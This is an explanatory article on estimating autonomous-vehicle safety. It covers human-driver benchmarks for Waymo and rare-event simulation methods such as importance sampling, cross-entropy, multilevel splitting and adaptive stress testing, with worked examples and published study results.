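A ratio of 0.18 may be low because the taxis are safe or because the human benchmark is too high. Waymo raises its human injury rate to allow for injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which an official estimate puts at 32 per cent. Without this adjustment, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82 to 74 per cent. The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

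Using the wrong unit is a bigger mistake. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one. Waymo counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the 3.3 human-driven vehicles that crash per million miles, not the 1.9 crashes. Using the lower figure would make the taxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are, relative to human drivers.

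Drunk drivers and old cars make the average human driver easier to beat, as critics may also object, but they seem to explain only part of Waymo's lead. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that alcohol is involved in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. If the same share applied to crashes with serious injuries, removing the alcohol-related ones would reduce the human total from 58 to about 34, still far above Waymo's three. Old cars seem to matter less. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its taxis had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

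These objections change the size of the advantage but not its direction. If a fleet were only 20 per cent better than human drivers, any of the larger adjustments could reverse the result.

### Before the first trip

Waymo's taxis had to be allowed onto the streets before the company could build its record of 271 million miles. Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, to decide whether to release software, and it describes its crash comparisons as a check after release.

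A company can limit the harm while it builds a record. Suppose its delivery robot hits someone on one trip in 100,000, ten times the target rate. The company then has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a collision within 300,000 trips. If it starts with a few robots and stops them all at the first collision, it can usually keep the number of victims to one. This rule would also stop many robots that meet the target, so the company would need to investigate each collision before deciding whether to continue.

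Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability, with rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society might accept a less strict requirement for some systems early in their lives, which they regard as a political decision about acceptable risk. Either way, the company still has to justify the first trips with evidence from tests, proofs or simulation.

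## The case for rare-event simulation: how the methods work

A collision in a simulator hurts nobody, so the company can simulate as many trips as its computers allow before the first robot leaves the depot. But collisions are as rare on a realistic simulated street as on a real one. Rare-event simulation makes collisions more frequent, then corrects the count for the increase.

The main argument for rare-event simulation is that the number of runs a tester needs depends on how rare failure is and how well she steers the simulator towards it, rather than directly on how many states the robot could reach. This is because a simulator can produce runs without listing those states.

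### From checking every state to sampling runs

An ordinary model checker finds out whether a collision can happen. A probabilistic model checker also calculates how likely it is. The engineer attaches a probability to each permitted change, and the checker works out, for every state s, the probability that a run from there ends in failure:

$$P_{\text{fail}}(s)=\sum_{x} p(x\mid s)\,P_{\text{fail}}(s')$$

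Here s′ is the state that follows s after the disturbance x. The probability is 1 if the robot has already hit someone and 0 if the trip has ended safely. Each state has its own equation, so a model with 10⁵⁵ states has 10⁵⁵ equations, and state explosion is as much of a problem as before.

Statistical model checking avoids the equations by simulating many runs, checking each one against the requirement and calculating the share that fail. If the simulator records ten states a second, a ten-minute trip produces 6,000 states to check, however many others the robot might have visited. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) suggests that this may be the only feasible way to measure the performance of many complex systems, and notes that separate computers can easily share the work because the runs are independent. The result is an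 estimate with a margin of error rather than an exact answer.

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) explains that exhaustive checking and sampling have opposite weaknesses. Exhaustive checking finds a rare failure as easily as a common one, but becomes difficult when the system has a large number of states. Sampling still works on such a system, but the sampled runs may never include the failure.

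### How many runs plain sampling needs

In plain Monte Carlo, the tester draws N runs from the disturbance model and divides the number of failures by N. Each run counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N. The square root of the result is the typical error, and dividing that by p gives the relative error:

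$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

When the failure probability p is small, the typical relative error of an estimate from N runs is close to 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures. A typical error of 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. If a robot hits someone on one trip in a million, the tester needs about 100 million runs. For a probability of one in a billion, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of 100 billion runs.

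If one simulated trip takes a second of computing, a hundred computers can finish 100 million trips in about twelve days, but need about 32 years for 100 billion. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) calls for tests that keep pace with software updates, which may arrive daily.

As with counting failures on real streets, the formula doesn't include the number of states or the complexity of the software. Norden and colleagues treat the whole driving system as a black box and need only one number from each run, which measures how safe it was. A large neural network that no one has managed to prove safe is no harder to sample than a short list of rules, although each run may take longer to compute. An outside tester could estimate a vehicle's failure probability without seeing the manufacturer's code.

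### Importance sampling

Suppose that a child runs out in front of the delivery robot on one trip in 10,000, and that the robot hits the child on one in a hundred of those trips. If it never hits anyone else, its failure probability is one in a million per trip.

A tester changes the simulator so that a child runs out on every second trip. She sees a collision about once in 200 runs. Because she has made the child 5,000 times as frequent, she counts each collision as 1/5,000 of a collision. In 20,000 runs she expects 100 collisions, which count as 0.02. Dividing by 20,000 gives an estimated collision rate of one in a million runs. The typical error is about 10 per cent, the same as for 100 million runs of plain sampling.

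This is importance sampling. In general, the tester draws runs from a proposal distribution q instead of the disturbance model p, and gives each run x the weight p(x)/q(x). Her estimate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of runs. To find its average value, multiply the weight of each failure by the chance of drawing it:

$$\sum_{x\ \text{fails}} q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\sum_{x\ \text{fails}} p(x)=P_{\text{fail}}$$

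The proposal q cancels out of the estimate's expected value, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the whole experiment. This requires only that q give some chance to every failure possible under p.

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong nearly every time. If the robot also hits an adult on one in a million trips without a child, the true failure probability is about two in a million. The tester simulates only 10,000 trips without a child, so about 99 times out of 100 she sees none of these collisions and reports about half the true figure. About one time in 100, she sees one and reports about fifty times the true figure.

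Some proposals are better than others, and there is a best one:

$$q^{*}(x)=\frac{p(x)}{P_{\text{fail}}}\ \text{ if } x \text{ fails, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Under this proposal, every run fails and every weight equals the failure probability, so a single run gives that probability exactly. In the earlier example, with five collisions at dusk and one by the van per million trips, the ideal simulator would produce the collision at dusk five times out of six and the collision by the van one time out of six, each with a weight of six in a million.

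The tester can't use this proposal directly, because she would already have to know which runs fail and how probable failure is. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) adds that finding perfect settings for the simulator typically requires going through all the transitions in the model, which brings back the exhaustive search that sampling was meant to avoid. But she can still use the formula as a guide and aim to sample failures often, and in proportion to their true probability.

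### A worked example with a known answer

Suppose the only disturbance is an error in the robot's estimate of its distance from a pedestrian. The error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the robot hits the pedestrian if it overestimates the distance by more than 45 centimetres, or 4.5 standard deviations. The probability of a collision is about 3.4 in a million. Plain sampling needs about 29 million runs to estimate this probability with a typical error of 10 per cent.

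The tester now moves the average error from zero to 45 centimetres and leaves the spread alone, so about half of her runs end in a collision. If x is the error in standard deviations, the weight of a run is

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4.5)^2/2}}=e^{\,10.125-4.5x}$$

A collision with an error of 45 centimetres counts as about 0.00004 of a collision, and one with an error of 55 centimetres as 0.0000004, because errors this large are much rarer in reality than in the simulation.

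The number of runs she needs depends on how much these weights vary. If w is the weight of a failure and 0 for a safe run, then for a relative error ε,

$$N=\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]}{P_{\text{fail}}^2}-1\right)\approx 100\times(6.09-1)\approx 510$$

Importance sampling has reduced 29 million runs to about 510.

Moving the average too far loses most of this gain. If the tester moves it to 90 centimetres, nearly every run ends in a collision, but she needs about 10 million runs. Most of her simulated errors are now so large that they almost never happen in reality, so they have almost no weight. Collisions with errors just over 45 centimetres, which make up most of the true probability, have become rare in her simulator. If she stopped after 510 runs, her estimate would usually be far too low.

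She can guard against a poor proposal by drawing half of the runs from the original disturbance model and half from her proposal, a method called defensive importance sampling. Each weight is then p divided by the average of p and q, so it can never exceed 2. Even if the proposal is poor, she needs at most about twice as many runs as with plain sampling.

### Learning where to sample

In the example, the tester knew that failures begin at 45 centimetres. With a real robot she usually doesn't know this, and plain sampling may produce no failures for her to learn from. The cross-entropy method solves this problem by temporarily lowering the standard for what counts as a failure.

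In each round, the tester draws, say, 1,000 runs from the current proposal and sorts them by how close they came to failure. She keeps the worst 10 per cent, weights them by p/q, and chooses the new proposal that best fits them, as measured by cross-entropy. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the best fit is the one whose average equals the weighted average of those runs.

Applied to the distance errors, and ignoring random variation between rounds, the method gives:

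| Round | Average error in the simulator | The worst 10% begin at | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | 12.8 cm | 17.5 cm |
| 2 | 17.5 cm | 30.4 cm | 33.2 cm |
| 3 | 33.2 cm | Over 45 cm, so use 45 | 47.0 cm |

By the third round, more than a tenth of the runs end in actual collisions, so the tester can use collision itself as the standard. She has used 3,000 runs for learning and needs about 510 more for the estimate.

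The weights matter during learning as well as at the end. Without them, each new proposal would fit whatever the previous one produced, and the average would keep rising past 47 centimetres in later rounds.

Corso and colleagues report in their survey that testers usually keep 1 to 20 per cent of the runs in each round, and that researchers have applied the method to aircraft collision avoidance and driverless cars. Improving the proposal from one round to the next is an older idea in this field. Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen (2006), in *Adaptive importance sampling for probabilistic validation of advanced driver assistance systems*, fitted a smooth curve to the results of each round and sampled from it in the next.

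Testers can also learn from earlier versions of a system, which fail more often and so provide more examples of failure. The survey describes work by Uesato and colleagues, who used earlier versions of a learned system to predict which disturbances are dangerous. This works to the extent that the finished system fails in similar ways.

### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling requires the tester to write down a distribution for the disturbances, which is difficult if a trip involves thousands of them. Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris described in 1951 for calculations in particle physics, works on the runs themselves. For the delivery robot, it might go as follows:

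1. Simulate 1,000 trips and score each by severity, for example by how close the robot came to a pedestrian.
2. Set a threshold that the most dangerous 100 trips pass.
3. Discard the other 900 and replace them with copies of the 100. Vary each copy so that it takes a new course, but stays past the threshold.
4. Repeat with stricter and stricter thresholds until the last one is a collision.
5. Multiply together the shares of trips that passed each threshold.

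The last step follows from the rules of probability. Suppose that one trip in ten brings the robot within 2 metres of a pedestrian, and one in ten of those brings it within 1 metre. Then one trip in a hundred brings it within 1 metre. With K thresholds, each stricter than the last,

$$P_{\text{fail}}=P_1\times P_2\times\cdots\times P_K$$

where each P is the chance that a run which has passed the previous threshold also passes this one. Six thresholds with a chance of 0.1 each give 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The tester never has to wait for an event rarer than one in ten.

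For each level, 1,000 independent runs give a squared relative error of 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. The squared errors of the six levels approximately add up:

$$\sqrt{6\times 0.009}\approx 0.23$$

So 6,000 runs give a typical error of about 23 per cent, for which plain sampling needs about 18 million. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. For a typical error of 10 per cent, the same idealised calculation gives:

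| Failure probability | Runs of plain sampling | Levels of 0.1 | Runs of splitting, all levels together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 100,000 | 3 | 8,100 |
| One in a million | 100 million | 6 | 32,400 |
| One in a billion | 100 billion | 9 | 72,900 |

When the failure probability p falls from one in a million to one in a billion, plain sampling needs a thousand times as many runs, but splitting needs only a little more than twice as many. Norden and colleagues state the general rule that, for a fixed number of runs per level, the squared relative error of splitting grows with the logarithm of 1/p, while that of plain sampling grows with 1/p.

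These figures are idealised because they treat the runs at each level as independent. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) states the same condition when it describes the product as an unbiased estimate. In practice, copies share a history. If all 100 surviving trips descend from the same three originals, the next 1,000 contain much less information than 1,000 independent trips, so the error is larger than the formula gives.

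### Making the copies differ

There are two common ways to vary the copies. The first, used in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024), keeps each copied run up to the moment it first passes the threshold and simulates the rest again with fresh random disturbances. A trip in which a pedestrian has already stepped off the kerb might continue with her turning back, stopping or walking on. This requires a simulator that can restart from the middle of a run.

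Norden and colleagues instead make small random changes to the disturbances in a run, using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique. The changes follow the disturbance model, and the program rejects any that take the run back across the threshold. The method works with a simulator that can only start a run from the beginning. But if two kinds of failure are very different, small changes may never lead from one to the other, and the tester then finds only the kinds that her early runs approached.

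*Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) describes the version that sets thresholds during the simulation from the scores of the current runs, so she doesn't need to guess them beforehand. She still has to decide how many runs to discard each time. If she discards only a few, each share is easy to estimate but there are many rounds. If she discards most of them, there are fewer rounds, and more of the new runs can be simulated in parallel. Innes and Ramamoorthy found that their results were sensitive to this choice. For their rarest failure, discarding too few or too many runs often left only runs with identical scores, and the method could not continue.

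*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) compares two ways to organise the copying of runs. Fixed Effort simulates level by level, as in the steps above. RESTART splits a run whenever it rises to a more dangerous level and merges the copies if they fall back. The efficiency of both methods depends strongly on where the thresholds are.

### Choosing the severity score

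The score should be higher for situations that are more likely to lead to failure. Closest distance is a common choice for cars and aircraft, but it can mislead. A robot waiting beside a crowded bus stop is very close to many people but unlikely to hit them. A robot approaching a parked van at full speed may be more likely to hit someone, even if no pedestrian is visible within 20 metres. A tester who uses distance alone will mostly copy situations like the bus stop.

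*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) deals with failures that depend on timing. For example, the robot might block a crossing if its battery runs out before a technician arrives. A score that records only whether the battery is low is the same whether the technician is five minutes or five hours away. The paper presents an automatic way to derive scores that include timers, such as the time until the technician arrives.

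Requirements often involve more than distance. If engineers write them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, a program can calculate a score called robustness. For the requirement "always stay at least half a metre from pedestrians", robustness is the smallest distance during the run minus half a metre. It is positive if the robot kept the rule and negative if it broke it. For two requirements joined by "and", robustness is the smaller of the two scores. Corso and colleagues warn in their survey that quantities with larger numerical values can dominate the result. Taking the smaller score can have the opposite effect. If one margin is in metres and the other in millimetres per second, the score in metres is nearly always smaller, so the search ignores speed.

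If the simulator reports only "collision" or "no collision", splitting won't work because there are no intermediate thresholds. One alternative is to fit a statistical model to the runs so far and use its predictions of where failures lie to choose the next run. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach, which suits simulators that need a lot of computation for each run.

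### Comparing the methods on a lane change

Innes and Ramamoorthy tested several methods on a simulated motorway, where a car had to change lanes to avoid an obstacle. The only random element was the car's errors in detecting other vehicles. They used the methods to estimate how often the car would break each of four traffic rules, and compared the estimates with the results of 100,000 ordinary simulation runs.

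| Traffic rule | Reference | 250 plain runs | Cross-entropy method | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.012 | 0.000007 | 0.0088 |
| No unnecessary braking | 0.0020 | 0 | Less than 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0015 |
| Keep traffic flowing | 0.0036 | 0 | Less than 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0047 |
| Don't go faster than traffic on the left | 0.000048 | 0 | 0 | 0.00035 |

For the first three rules, splitting gave estimates within about a third of the reference value. The cross-entropy method did badly, although it produced more failures as it learned for the rule on traffic flow. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that the method had settled on a small set of improbable failures, much like the tester who moves the average error to 90 centimetres. A proposal that produces many failures is therefore not necessarily a good one.

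The comparison favours splitting more than it appears to, because splitting used extra simulation that the plain sampler did not. Splitting began with 250 runs and then re-simulated parts of runs in batches of 25. For a rule that the car breaks twice in a thousand runs, this comes to about 1,500 partial runs. For the last rule, the splitting estimate was seven times the reference. That reference is also uncertain, because it is based on about five failures, which gives a typical error of about 45 per cent by the Monte Carlo formula.

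### Runs made of many decisions

Importance sampling is harder for long trips because a trip's weight is the product of the weights of all its steps. Suppose a pedestrian moves towards the road with probability 0.1 each second, and the tester raises this to 0.2 throughout a hundred-second trip. Each second in which the pedestrian moves towards the road multiplies the weight by 0.5, and every other second multiplies it by 1.125. After a hundred seconds, the weights vary so much that, by a standard measure, 43,000 runs contain about as much information as 100 runs of equal weight. For a trip ten times as long, no practical number of runs would be enough. The number of runs needed therefore grows with the length of the trip if the tester chooses the altered probabilities badly, even though it doesn't depend directly on the number of states.

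The remedy is to change the odds only when it matters. While nobody is near the robot, the tester leaves the disturbance model alone, and the weight stays at 1. When a pedestrian approaches, she makes a dangerous step more likely. The ideal proposal raises or lowers the true probability of each disturbance by the same factor as the disturbance raises or lowers the danger:

$$\frac{q^{*}(x\mid s)}{p(x\mid s)}=\frac{P_{\text{fail}}(s')}{P_{\text{fail}}(s)}$$

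In a simple example, the pedestrian steps out with probability 0.1. The chance of a collision is 1 in 100 if she steps out and 1 in 10,000 if she stays on the kerb. The overall chance is then 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00109, and the ideal simulator makes her step out with probability 0.001/0.00109, or about 92 per cent.

The failure probabilities in this formula are the same ones that a probabilistic model checker calculates, using one equation for each state. An error in them makes the result of exhaustive checking wrong, but importance sampling requires only a rough guess. A poor guess makes the proposal less efficient, but the weights still correct the estimate on average.

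Corso, Kim and colleagues train neural networks to choose the disturbances based on the current state. The training resembles reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Like the cross-entropy method, it gradually raises the standard for what counts as a failure. The tester needs only the true and altered probabilities of the disturbances she controls. She doesn't need a formula for the simulator's physics, because the physics affects p and q equally and cancels in the weight.

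One test of the new method used a controller that balances an upright rod against random pushes for 20 steps. The rod falls in about 2 to 2.5 runs per 100,000, depending on the kind of push. Plain sampling with 50,000 runs produces about one fall, and its estimates were off by about 100 per cent on average. A cross-entropy method that ignored the state of the rod was off by 25 to 62 per cent, and the best version of the new method was off by 10 or 11 per cent. The test can't show much greater precision than this, because the rate used as the true value came from 5 million plain runs and has a typical error of 9 or 10 per cent itself.

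The rod can fall to the left or the right. When the pushes were continuous, a single network tended to learn only one side, giving an estimate of about half the true rate. Training several networks together let each learn one side. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) addresses the same problem by combining a form of splitting with adaptive importance sampling. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), by Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, also combines two methods, a search for new kinds of failure and closer sampling of those already found.

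A street is far more complex than a rod that gets one push per step. In early experiments, the methods of Corso, Kim and colleagues failed when there were many disturbances to choose at each step. Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that splitting suits driving better, because driving failures often result from errors that build up over time. Splitting copies a run along with its accumulated errors, so the tester doesn't need a formula for reproducing those errors.

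### Adaptive stress testing

A falsification tool that searches for any failure may return a bizarre one, such as five pedestrians jumping in front of the robot in the same second. Norden and colleagues argue that collections of such cases don't help engineers decide what to fix first. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure instead.

Adaptive stress testing uses a reinforcement-learning program to search for failures by choosing the disturbances at each step of a simulation. The program receives the logarithm of each disturbance's probability as a reward, and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the run with the highest total is the most probable failure. For example, three disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1, score −6.9 in total, while one with a probability of 0.0001 scores −9.2.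 If both runs end in a collision, the first has the higher score.

Corso and colleagues describe in their survey how researchers used the method on ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions. In that work, a failure was a near miss, which the survey defines as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

Adaptive stress testing produces an example of a failure and the probability of that example, which is different from the total probability of failure. Suppose the delivery robot can hit someone in 10,000 ways that each have a probability of one in ten billion, and in one other way that has a probability of one in a hundred million. If adaptive stress testing works perfectly, it finds the most likely one. The total probability of failure is just over one in a million, about a hundred times as high. An engineer should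 still repair the fault, and a tester can use the run as a starting point for importance sampling, but a regulator who mistook the run's probability for the robot's failure rate would underestimate that rate by a factor of about 100.

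## Whether a simulated failure probability can be trusted

A rare-event estimate can be wrong because the tester sampled the simulator badly or because the simulator doesn't match the real world closely enough. Researchers usually check for the first error by running the same simulator many more times with plain sampling and comparing the results. This check can't detect the second error, because both estimates come from the same simulator.

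### Estimates for cars, rockets and aircraft

Norden and colleagues estimated a failure probability for OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system for motorways. In the CARLA driving simulator, OpenPilot shared about a kilometre of road with five other vehicles for up to ten seconds. The disturbance model varied the weather, the starting positions and speeds, and the other drivers' behaviour. A run was a failure if the car came within 0.1 seconds of a collision. They used multilevel splitting, starting from 450 runs, and compared the result with a reference estimate from about 160,000 plain runs. The failure probability was about one in 10,000, so the reference runs contained only about 16 failures, which gives the reference estimate a typical error of about 25 per cent.

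For the rarest events, splitting gave estimates with up to ten times lower variance than plain sampling with the same number of runs. Importance sampling with a neural network trained on the failures that splitting found reduced the variance about a hundredfold. Plain sampling did better than splitting for events more common than one in a thousand.

The runs also exposed a fault that tests of separate components would have missed. When low sun blinded the camera, OpenPilot's vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car in front. The planning software did not allow enough for this uncertainty and accelerated into the car.

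In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues tested their method on a toy car that has to climb a hill, two rocket designs landing in gusty wind, and two programs that race cars on random tracks. Every method could use the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the system. The reference failure probabilities came from 50 million plain runs, or 2 million for the slow racing simulator. The table gives typical errors, calculated from the mean squared errors over ten trials.

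| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 24 in 100,000 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | About 2.5 in 100,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | About 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did worse than plain sampling on the hill-climbing car because the failures formed an irregular shape that was hard to explore through small changes to a run. The two racing programs had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one failed more than twice as often.

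Moss and colleagues studied a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They varied the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, and generated the images in the flight simulator X-Plane. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 chosen cases. Moss and colleagues estimated the failure probability at 0.58 per cent after allowing for how unusual those cases were. They did not have a reference value to check this against, although about 17,000 plain runs would have provided one with a typical error of 10 per cent. Their method calculates the probability from a statistical model fitted to the 999 results, so no weights correct the answer if that model is wrong. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's error was below 1 per cent.

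Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, compared four methods on four simulated systems. They repeated every trial ten times, with 50,000 runs each time, and calculated each reference value from 10 million plain runs. The simulations drew the random pushes, sensor errors or movements of others from assumed distributions.

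| System | Random inputs per run | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy method | Corso, Kim and colleagues' method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright rod | 20 | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian crossing | 500 | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 40 | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 fighter avoiding the ground | 1,200 | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

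The percentages are average errors. The reference values themselves have typical errors of 4 to 7 per cent, so the new method's 6 per cent error on the rod is about as good as this test can show.

All four studies estimate a failure probability, and three compare their estimate with one from plain sampling. This was possible because the failures were common enough for plain sampling to find. Plain sampling cannot realistically provide that comparison when the target is one failure in a billion runs. The good results above are therefore evidence about failures thousands of times more frequent than the ones aviation regulators care about.

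### A commercial truck

Most of these tests used simple controllers or research software, which fail more often than a commercial product should. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of an autonomous truck developed by Torc Robotics. Torc helped fund the study and employs three of its nine authors.

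In the simulated scenario, a car merges into the truck's lane on a motorway. At every time step, the simulator adds a random error to the car's position as the truck perceives it. The errors follow a normal distribution whose spread grows with the distance to the car. If the distances are in metres, the standard deviation for a car 50 metres ahead is 2 metres along the road and a little over 0.2 metres across it. The researchers did not change the planning software, and they counted a run as a failure if the truck hit the car.

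The search for collisions used adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling. The diffusion method trains a neural network to generate sequences of errors. It keeps the 30 per cent of sequences that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the network on them and repeats.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs that ended in a collision | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
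| Plain sampling | None | 2,000 | None | 26 hours |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | 14 hours |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | About 3% | 17 hours |

This is good evidence that the search methods can find failures in commercial software that plain sampling misses. The comparison leaves out about 4,500 further runs used to tune adaptive stress testing. Even so, the diffusion method found nine collisions in 300 test runs, while plain sampling found none in 2,000.

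Neither method estimates how often the truck would crash. The 94.6 per cent figure measures how well the search program learned to cause collisions. During tuning, the share of runs that ended in a collision ranged from 3 to 100 per cent, depending on settings such as how fast the program learned. Turning the collisions into a failure probability would require weighting them as in importance sampling, which the researchers did not do. The plain runs give more information about the truck's failure rate. By the zero-failure bound, 2,000 runs without a collision give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1.5 per thousand merges of this kind under this noise model, which is a weak bound for a truck.

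The searches found different kinds of collision. Adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one pattern and used much less probable errors than the diffusion method did. Warner and colleagues report that individual collision runs from the diffusion method were about as probable as individual ordinary runs. Collisions can still be rare, because far fewer of the possible runs may end in one. Similarly, every sequence of a hundred fair coin tosses is equally probable, but getting eighty heads is rare because very few sequences contain eighty heads.

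The simulated collisions are useful to an engineer even if their probability is unknown. The diffusion method produced nine collisions in 300 runs. Four were unavoidable because the truck could not brake hard enough, and the other five were failures of the planner. The runs also included ten near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding.

Warner and colleagues also looked for patterns in 300 failures from adaptive stress testing, using principal component analysis, which summarises many related measurements with a few typical patterns. They grouped the patterns into three types and converted each type back into a sequence of errors. These sequences caused collisions in every scenario tested. When they moved the point at which the car merged by 5 metres in either direction, the trained search program caused a collision in all 200 runs. The truck's weakness therefore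 extended beyond one exact arrangement of vehicles.

The patterns also included errors that did nothing to cause the collision. A collision required an error to the left, but the search program first added errors to the right. An engineer who treated the whole pattern as an explanation would look for a fault that doesn't exist.

### Missing a kind of failure

In the earlier example, the delivery robot hit a pedestrian if it overestimated the distance by more than 45 centimetres, which had a probability of 3.4 in a million. Suppose the robot also fails when it underestimates the distance by more than 44 centimetres, because it swerves away from the pedestrian and hits someone else. This adds 5.4 in a million, so the true failure probability is 8.8 in a million.

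A tester who knows only about the overestimates moves the average error in her simulator to 45 centimetres, as before. After 510 runs, she reports a failure probability of 3.4 in a million, with a typical error of 10 per cent. Her 95 per cent interval runs from about 2.7 to 4.1 in a million, and the true value is more than twice the upper end.

She cannot detect the problem from her results. The chance that a given run contains an underestimate of more than 44 centimetres is about 3 in 10¹⁹. If one did, it would count as at least ten trillion collisions, and her estimated "probability" would be about 20 billion. The method is correct on average because of these absurd but almost impossible results. She would need about 4 × 10²⁰ runs to reach a true typical error of 10 per cent, compared with 11 million using plain sampling.

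Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove a general version of this result. They consider failures on both sides of a normal distribution and a sampler centred on one side. As failures become rarer, the estimate approaches the probability of failure on that side alone, while the error calculated from the sample stays small. In one of their experiments, a simple cross-entropy method found only one of two failure regions and estimated about half the true probability, with an apparent error usually below 5 per cent. Splitting gave estimates 30 to 40 per cent too low.

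Repeating the experiment may not expose the mistake either. In Delecki and colleagues' test with the upright rod, the cross-entropy method sampled only falls to one side. Its estimates were 54 per cent too low on average and varied by only about 5 percentage points over ten trials. An engineer who saw ten similar estimates would probably trust them.

A tester who knows about both kinds of failure can easily fix this by drawing half of her runs around an overestimate of 45 centimetres and half around an underestimate of 44, and weighting each run by its probability under this mixture. About 530 runs give a typical error of 10 per cent. In Arief and colleagues' experiment, a cross-entropy method with two normal distributions instead of one also performed well. But the two distributions matched that problem's two failure regions, and a tester with a real robot doesn't know how many regions to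 look for.

Delecki and colleagues' method does not require the number of ways a system can fail to be specified in advance. Its neural network responds to the system's current state, so it can push the rod left when the rod leans left and right when it leans right, and the method found both kinds of fall. This is encouraging, but the evidence is experimental, and a rod has only two ways to fall.

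### What it takes to rule out a missed failure

No sampling method can rule out a hidden failure with few runs unless it makes some assumption about where failures occur. Suppose that a tester divides all possible trips into a million groups, each with a true probability of one in a million. Whatever proposal she uses, at least one group gets no more than a millionth of her runs. If the robot fails only in that group, and the other runs give no clue to it, she needs about three million runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, as in the zero-failure bound. A method that needs fewer runs has to use some clue, such as a severity score that rises as the robot approaches danger.

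Arief and colleagues assume that making a disturbance stronger never turns a failure into a safe run. Suppose the delivery robot faces an error in distance and a delay in its brakes. If a run with an error of 30 centimetres and a delay of 0.2 seconds is safe, then every run in which both are smaller must be safe too. On a plot of error against delay, these milder runs fill a rectangle. The tester treats every run outside the rectangles found this way as a failure, even though most of them may be safe.

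A neural network then draws a smoother boundary that never enlarges the cleared area. The program looks for the most probable point in each part of the remaining area and samples around all of these points. The result is an upper bound on the failure probability. Arief and colleagues require that an estimate P̂ satisfy

$$\Pr\left(\hat P < (1-\varepsilon)P_{\text{fail}}\right)\le\delta$$

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the reported value has at most a 5 per cent chance of being more than 10 per cent too low, but it may be much too high. In the two-region experiment, the bounds always contained the true value, which at one setting was about 4 in 10²⁴. Without the neural network's smoother boundary, the upper bound was up to a hundred times higher.

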